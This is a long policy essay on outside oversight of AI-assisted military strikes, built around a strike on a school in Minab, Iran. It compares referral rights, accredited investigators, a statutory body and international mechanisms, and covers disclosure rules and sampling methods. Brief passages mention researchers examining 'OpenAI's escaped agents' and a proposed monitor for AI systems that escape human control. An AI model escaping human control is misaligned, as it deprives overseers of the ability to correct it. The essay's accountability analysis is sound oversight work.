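By early December, 280 days after the strike, the Pentagon had published no report and the government had named nobody as responsible. Amnesty's American section called for reparations in June, but there is no sign that any family in Minab has received a payment. Central Command has reportedly tightened its targeting procedures before any admission.

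It is also unknown whether the inquiry thoroughly examined AI's role. Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he does not know whether or how Claude was used to select targets in Iran. If Anthropic doesn't know, the only way to find out is through the Pentagon's records.

The new Congress will ask for those records when it meets in January 2027 with Democrats chairing the committees, which can issue subpoenas. Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026) reports that the White House has warned that the Democrats' planned investigations may amount to "blatant criminality", although Attorney General Todd Blanche said his department would keep working with Congress. A subpoena could bring the target file and the review log to a committee's secure room, but families in Minab and the investigators who reconstructed the strike would still need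 the unclassified version.

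## Could outside investigators become a formal layer of oversight?

A subpoena works only while a committee chair cares about the case. A permanent arrangement would let outside investigators submit any well-documented case to an authority and get an answer, regardless of who won the last election. Neither the United States nor Britain gives them that right for military strikes, but other fields have tried most parts of such an arrangement.

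Suppose again that a missile has destroyed a building that neighbours call a clinic. An outside group has located the building, timed the strike and named the dead. What happens to its file depends on the design:

| Design | What happens to the file | Who sees the official records | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to refer | The authority must answer set questions by a deadline | Only the authority | Military channels that already accept outside reports |
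| Accredited investigators | Vetted outsiders read the records of that strike | The authority and the vetted outsiders | EU rules on researchers' access to platform data |
| Statutory body | A public agency takes over the case and compels evidence | The agency | Air-accident investigation |
| International mechanism | An intergovernmental body checks the file and questions the state | The body, if the state cooperates | Nuclear inspectors and UN evidence mechanisms |

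### A right to refer a case

The group would file its coordinates, footage and names. The authority might then have 14 days to confirm whether it struck that place and 90 days to explain how it chose the target. It could refuse to answer a question but would have to give a reason. This design would require the fewest new resources, because it mostly adds deadlines to something armed forces already do.

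The authority has to face a penalty if it misses the deadline. *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 in June to approve the defence bill, which included a threat to cut Hegseth's travel money. The threat alone did not get the Minab report published.

A default finding would probably work better. If the authority missed the deadline, the group's account would count as established when the family claimed compensation. Similarly, the European Court of Human Rights can draw conclusions against a government that withholds documents without good reason.

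A deadline wouldn't have helped the al-Rawi family, though. Central Command answered questions about the al-Qaim strike, but it couldn't tell whether AI had helped pick the target. A right to ask questions is of little use unless the authority also has to keep records.

### Accredited investigators

The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers study the internal data of online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The system opened in October 2025 and works like this:

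1. A researcher applies to a national regulator and shows that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the result, disclose who pays them and can protect the data.
2. The regulator sends the platform a request with a deadline.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, for example because the data would expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, and must propose an alternative.
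4. The regulator decides, and the researcher publishes the results free of charge.

The European Commission has also enforced the rules. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

In the clinic case, a vetted investigator would ask for one target file, its software log and its review record, and read them in a secure room. Under the EU rules, someone other than the platform settles disputes. A military version would need a judge or an independent inspector to do this, because the officials who classify the records work for the authority under investigation. The researchers who examined OpenAI's escaped agents had no independent party to settle disputes, and the company could redact their report.

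Accreditation would also limit investigators' public work. After reading a secret file, an investigator could hardly publish anything else about the same strike, because nobody could tell which facts came from the file. Groups would have to keep cleared staff away from their public work. Most of Bellingcat's volunteers would never get clearance, and some of the best journalists would refuse it.

### A body that can compel evidence

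Civil aviation is the usual model for this kind of oversight. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes must open an investigation whose only purpose is to prevent future accidents. Investigators should send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if they can. By that timetable, a preliminary report on Minab would have been due on 30 March.

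In the clinic case, the agency would treat the group's file as a lead. It would order the authority that day to preserve its logs, then collect them, interview the reviewers and publish its findings. The outsiders would have no access to the records, but they could compare the agency's report with what they already knew. Of the four designs, only this one would routinely find the cause of an error without depending on what the authority chose to hand over.

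Air-accident investigators have two advantages that a strike investigator would lack. Airliners carry flight recorders, so evidence already exists when an investigation begins. Airlines and governments also want to know why a plane crashed, because the next one could be theirs. A mistaken strike kills other countries' citizens, and the military responsible has the most to lose from publishing an honest report, even though it would also learn the most from one. The rules for air-accident investigations don't cover military aircraft.

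The idea is much more plausible for civilian agencies. Audit offices and data protection authorities can already demand records from a welfare office, and auditors' criticism led Rotterdam to pause its fraud model before journalists had analyzed it in detail. A law could require such bodies to consider outsiders' evidence and say what they did with it.

### An international mechanism

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, the agency compares each country's declarations with its own inspection findings and with other sources, including scientific papers and commercial satellite images. It asks the country to explain any discrepancies, and it also uses the images to plan visits.

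Outsiders have prompted official inspections before. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group held a press conference about nuclear facilities in Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, some of what the group revealed later proved accurate. The International Atomic Energy Agency could send inspectors to check which claims were true, but no outside group can send inspectors after a missile strike.

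Most of the information the agency uses comes from the countries themselves. Inspectors would therefore have nothing to compare with the clinic file unless armed forces declared their strikes, at least confidentially. Countries accept nuclear inspections partly because their neighbours do too and because they want access to nuclear technology. A comparable bargain for air strikes seems unlikely, except perhaps among allies who share weapons and targeting software.

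Satellite images don't replace access to a site either. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that earlier attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable. The agency answered that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan connected with Iran's enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026). The images could not show what was in the vehicles.

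The UN has also set up bodies to preserve evidence. The General Assembly created one for Syria in 2016, and the Human Rights Council created one for Myanmar in 2018. They gather material from governments, activists and witnesses, store it in a form that criminal courts can use, and prepare files for prosecutors. They can't compel a government to cooperate or put anyone on trial. Such a body would keep the clinic file safe, which matters when posts disappear within days, but the family might wait decades for a court with jurisdiction. Host governments can also end the work, as when a similar UN team in Iraq closed in September 2024 at Baghdad's request.

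Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitor for AI systems that escape human control. It would use open sources, belong to no single country, and rely on national AI safety institutes to get access to companies' private records. The same division of work would suit AI-assisted strikes, with outside investigators spotting anomalies and an official body requesting the logs.

### What the authority would have to disclose

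Under any of these designs, an authority could reply only that it takes civilian harm seriously. Outsiders could test most official accounts if they had four facts.

| Fact | Possible entry for the clinic | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the authority acted | One missile at these coordinates, 11:20 | Match it to footage and to the list of the dead |
| Whether it used AI, and at which step | Software ranked the target; name and version | Look for other strikes with the same fault |
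| Age of the data | Newest image 26 months old; file last checked five years ago | Compare both dates with public satellite archives |
| Who reviewed it, and for how long | Two officers, by role, four minutes each; images opened | Judge whether they could have noticed the mistake |

The age of the data is probably the most useful entry, because outsiders can check its significance themselves. If the Pentagon disclosed that the newest image in the Minab file dated from 2014, anyone with access to a satellite archive could see that Iran built the school's wall afterwards. Disclosing the date would also reveal very little about the satellite that took the picture.

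The entry on AI has to specify the step at which AI was used. Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", CNN reported. CNN also found that American law makes commanders responsible for those decisions but sets no explicit limit on where AI may be used in reaching them. His statement could be true even of a strike in which software found the building, ranked it and chose the missile.

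The software's name matters too, because a platform can contain several companies' models. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn Pentagon declaration that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to Maven's work in Iran. GIJN's *Guide to Investigating Tech and AI in Modern Warfare* advises reporters to trace both the chain of people who authorised an attack and the chain of companies and systems that made it possible. The four facts would give reporters a starting point for both.

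The length of a review doesn't show how careful it was. In the reported 20-second reviews of names from Lavender, Israeli officers in many cases only confirmed that the target was male, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). A ten-minute review that checked only this would be no better, so the log should record what the reviewer opened.

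Human Rights Watch also makes an argument that would give the review time legal weight. The law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on how much time they have. Human Rights Watch argues that if an army creates the time pressure itself by choosing a faster method, it can't use that pressure to excuse skipped checks. Armies will reply that speed also protects their own soldiers. But no one can apply the argument to a particular attack without a record of how long the review took.

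An authority could also write a flattering log after the event. A cheap safeguard is to compute a hash of each log entry on the day of the event and lodge the hash with a court. The hash would keep the contents private and expose any later change, but it would not detect an entry that was false when written.

### Proposals now on the table

Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing for talks in Geneva in June 2026, which the UN General Assembly had called for in resolution 80/58 on military AI. It wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions and immediate openness about AI's role in the use of force. It criticizes earlier international declarations on the subject for discussing "responsibility" only in the abstract, but its own call for openness doesn't specify what an armed force should publish after a strike.

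In *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), published by the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, the researcher Marta Bo asks whether a mistaken strike can be a crime, whether AI misidentified the school, and whether the use of AI would change the legal analysis. She writes that targeting platforms let planners choose their data and can flag old data for further checks. If Maven was running on outdated data, she argues, failing to set up these functions properly would break the duty to take precautions.

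That adds a good question to the disclosure list: was the age warning switched on, and what did people do when it appeared? In March, Bo thought human error was the key factor at Minab, relying on early reporting in The New York Times. According to later reports, Maven recommended the site and commanders bypassed warnings about old data, so her question about settings is more important than her provisional answer.

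U.S. senators introduced six military AI bills ahead of work on the annual defence bill. One of them, Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), would require AI systems to record target data, "decision logic" and operators' actions "to the maximum extent practicable", so that somebody could review an attack afterwards.

| Proposal | AI's role | Age of the data | Human review | Who would see it |
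|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | Disclosed at once | No unreliable or inappropriate data | At a pace people can follow | Not specified |
| Asser Institute | Traceable in logs | Warnings about old data | Recorded in decision logs | Investigators |
| Kelly bill | Recorded | Target data recorded, with no rule on age | Operators' actions recorded | The Pentagon, with classified briefings for Congress |

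Kelly's bill comes closest to creating the evidence an auditor needs, but its logging requirement could miss the Minab strike. The Pentagon would have to log incidents in which AI selected targets "inconsistent with commander intent or rules of engagement". If the commander meant to hit that building because the file listed it as a factory, the selection matched the commander's intent. An official could perhaps log the strike as a failure of human-machine interaction, or under the catch-all category, but nothing would require it.

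The bill would also model this log on aviation safety reporting. NASA runs the best-known US scheme, separately from the aviation regulator, and publishes reports with names removed. Under Kelly's bill, the Pentagon would run the log of its own systems, subject to classification rules, and brief the defence committees in secret twice a year.

Just Security compares the Senate bills and finds that none settles how much time or information a reviewer needs. Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that AI systems used in attacks make no more errors than trained people do. If the Pentagon published the results, outsiders would have something like the error rates they lack for Maven. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain outputs to a person for further review, but that wouldn't catch cases where the software assigns high confidence to a ten-year-old label.

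The House version of the defence bill includes a Pentagon programme to report and analyse AI incidents, according to the House Armed Services Committee. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the bill would also extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, so the directive would cover the kind of software that drew up target lists for Iran.

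The separate Senate bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless lawmakers pass them or fold them into the defence bill. The next Congress could still ask for the four facts about Minab without any new law. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions about AI targeting and civilian protection for lawmakers to put to defence officials.

### A thousand targets a day

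Even with perfect disclosure, someone would have to read a large volume of material. According to the Pentagon's sworn declaration, the campaign in Iran reached 2,000 targets in its first 96 hours. The pace fell after the first day, which had 1,000 or more, but the total still reached about 13,000 in 38 days.

Airwars is among the most productive outside groups. Writing for CIPS in autumn 2025, its director said it had identified more than 15,000 incidents of civilian harm and published just over 1,000. These figures seem to cover the two years since the Gaza war began, because Airwars' whole archive lists many more. If so, it publishes about 500 cases a year. At that rate, it would need two years to cover the first day's targets in Iran and 26 years to cover all of them.

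Investigating why someone chose a target takes longer than recording casualties. If each inquiry took one investigator three months, which is optimistic given how long the Afghan and Yemeni cases took, the first day's 1,000 targets would require 250 years of work, or five years for a staff of 50. All 13,000 would take the same staff 65 years.

Official inspectors would struggle too. The IAEA has a core of about 275 inspectors who regularly work in the field, and it carried out just over 3,000 field checks in 2024. At that rate, it would need more than four years to visit each target from those 38 days once. Nuclear inspectors also mostly visit sites whose operators are expecting them.

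Random sampling avoids much of this. Suppose that 5 per cent of the 13,000 strikes were mistakes, and that investigators pick strikes at random and determine whether each one was a mistake. The ranges below would contain the true rate 95 times out of 100.

| Strikes drawn | Mistakes found, on average | Range for the true rate | Time for 50 investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% | 6 months |
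| 400 | 20 | 3.3% to 7.6% | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.8% to 6.5% | 5 years |

The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the campaign. If AI let the air force strike ten times as many targets, a sample of 400 would still be enough. Sampling is the only part of outside oversight that can keep pace as AI increases the number of strikes.

Sampling could also help show whether AI makes mistakes more likely, which single cases can't. If AI-recommended strikes went wrong 10 per cent of the time and others 5 per cent, investigators would need to examine about 430 of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That would take the 50 investigators a little over four years. They would also need to know which strikes AI had recommended, and even then the difference might arise because those strikes had harder targets.

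A lottery is unlikely to select any particular disaster. A sample of 400 from 13,000 would have had a 3 per cent chance of including the Minab school. A body with 50 investigators could handle about 200 cases a year, so it might split its time equally between the lottery and cases that outsiders refer.

The lottery needs a complete list of strikes, and the authority shouldn't draw the sample itself. Outsiders can test the list against their own records. If they have solid evidence of 100 strikes and 30 are missing from the list, it is too incomplete to sample from. Unsolved cases also make the result uncertain. If investigators draw 100 strikes, find five mistakes and can't settle 30 others, the true number of mistakes in the sample could be from 5 to 35. Khan and Gopal avoided most of these problems in Iraq because they could visit every site.

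### Objections

Governments will object first that disclosure helps the enemy. This is partly true, since an opponent who learned that a target file is typically two years old would know how long a decoy might work. A six-month delay would remove much of that value, and a judge could see the most sensitive answers in private. The Netherlands has published the coordinates of its strikes against Islamic State. Secret campaigns are a harder case, because even confirming a strike reveals something. Exceptions also tend to grow. Tech Policy Press' *The good, bad and really weird AI provisions* describes how Biden-era guidance on national security AI let agencies waive its safeguards almost at will.

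Funders can stop paying outside investigators, as happened with the Conflict Observatory, a US State Department programme. Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab began work for the programme in 2022 with $6 million in federal money, according to the Yale Daily News article *Yale Humanitarian Research Lab resumes work after federal funding halt* (2025). The lab's task was to find out whether Russia was systematically taking children from occupied Ukraine.

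The lab's director describes the work in *Testimony of Nathaniel A. Raymond* (2025), a statement to a Senate subcommittee. Local officials had posted selfies with the children, some with the location attached. In 2023 an analyst noticed that the teal and yellow wallpaper behind a supposed Russian orphan had also appeared in a propaganda photograph of another child, which led the team to Russia's adoption websites. By December 2024 the team had told the UN Security Council of at least 314 children whom Russia had placed with families or listed for adoption.

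In February 2025 the State Department ended the funding. The researchers lost access to their database, according to Kyiv Independent's *Trump administration cuts funding for initiative tracking Russian abductions of Ukrainian children*. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Shutters Research Lab Tracking Stolen Ukrainian Children* (2025) warned that the decision might have compromised evidence of war crimes, and senators wrote to the secretary of state about it. The lab got six more weeks to hand its data to Ukraine and Europol, the EU's police agency, then lost its funding again in June. It continued on private donations, but in December Raymond expected the money to run out within four to six weeks.

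The lab was investigating Russia. A group that used American money to investigate American strikes would be in a far weaker position. Bollinger and colleagues regard long-term funding from outside the AI industry as the most valuable single reform, and suggest starting with foundations. Foundations can lose interest too, so it would be better to have an endowment or a fixed levy that no minister can cancel during an investigation, and to keep a second copy of the data in another country from the start.

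Coverage would be uneven because investigators find the most where people have phones and signal and write in a language the staff can read. A strike in Gaza therefore gets more attention than one in rural Somalia. Choosing cases by lottery corrects for this but leaves more cases unsolved. In those cases, an oversight body should follow the IAEA, which no longer draws a conclusion about countries whose old agreements limit its checks. Reporting that a case could not be resolved is useful if the authority refused to answer.

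Publishing locations can get people killed. The misread quarry in Yemen and the repair workshop in Kyiv justify a rule against publishing coordinates of undamaged sites. A formal channel would help, because a group that can send exact coordinates to an official has less need to post them. But the file it sends would be worth stealing, especially if it named witnesses.

The legal conflict is harder to resolve. Investigators would need protection from lawsuits over honest mistakes and from spying charges for looking at military sites. Officers will say little if their answers can put them in prison. Aviation deals with this by separating safety inquiries from blame, and American law bars the use of the official accident report in lawsuits for damages. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, wants victims of military AI to have a usable route to a remedy. A compromise would let families use the findings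 of fact in a compensation claim but keep the officers' statements out of criminal trials. Prosecutors would then have to build their own case, as they did after the downing of flight MH17.

Finally, an authority might treat outsiders as a free replacement for its own checks, and giving them a formal role could make cuts to those checks easier to defend. The Pentagon has already cut its civilian protection staff without that justification. According to an unnamed official in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the administration wanted to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence but needed Congress to change the law.

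The best protection is to make the outside channel depend on the internal one. If the authority must answer each referral within 90 days or lose by default, it needs staff who can find the file. Kelly's bill would set up a civilian harm office close to the defence secretary, but the secretary would choose its head, and the bill sets no minimum staff or budget.
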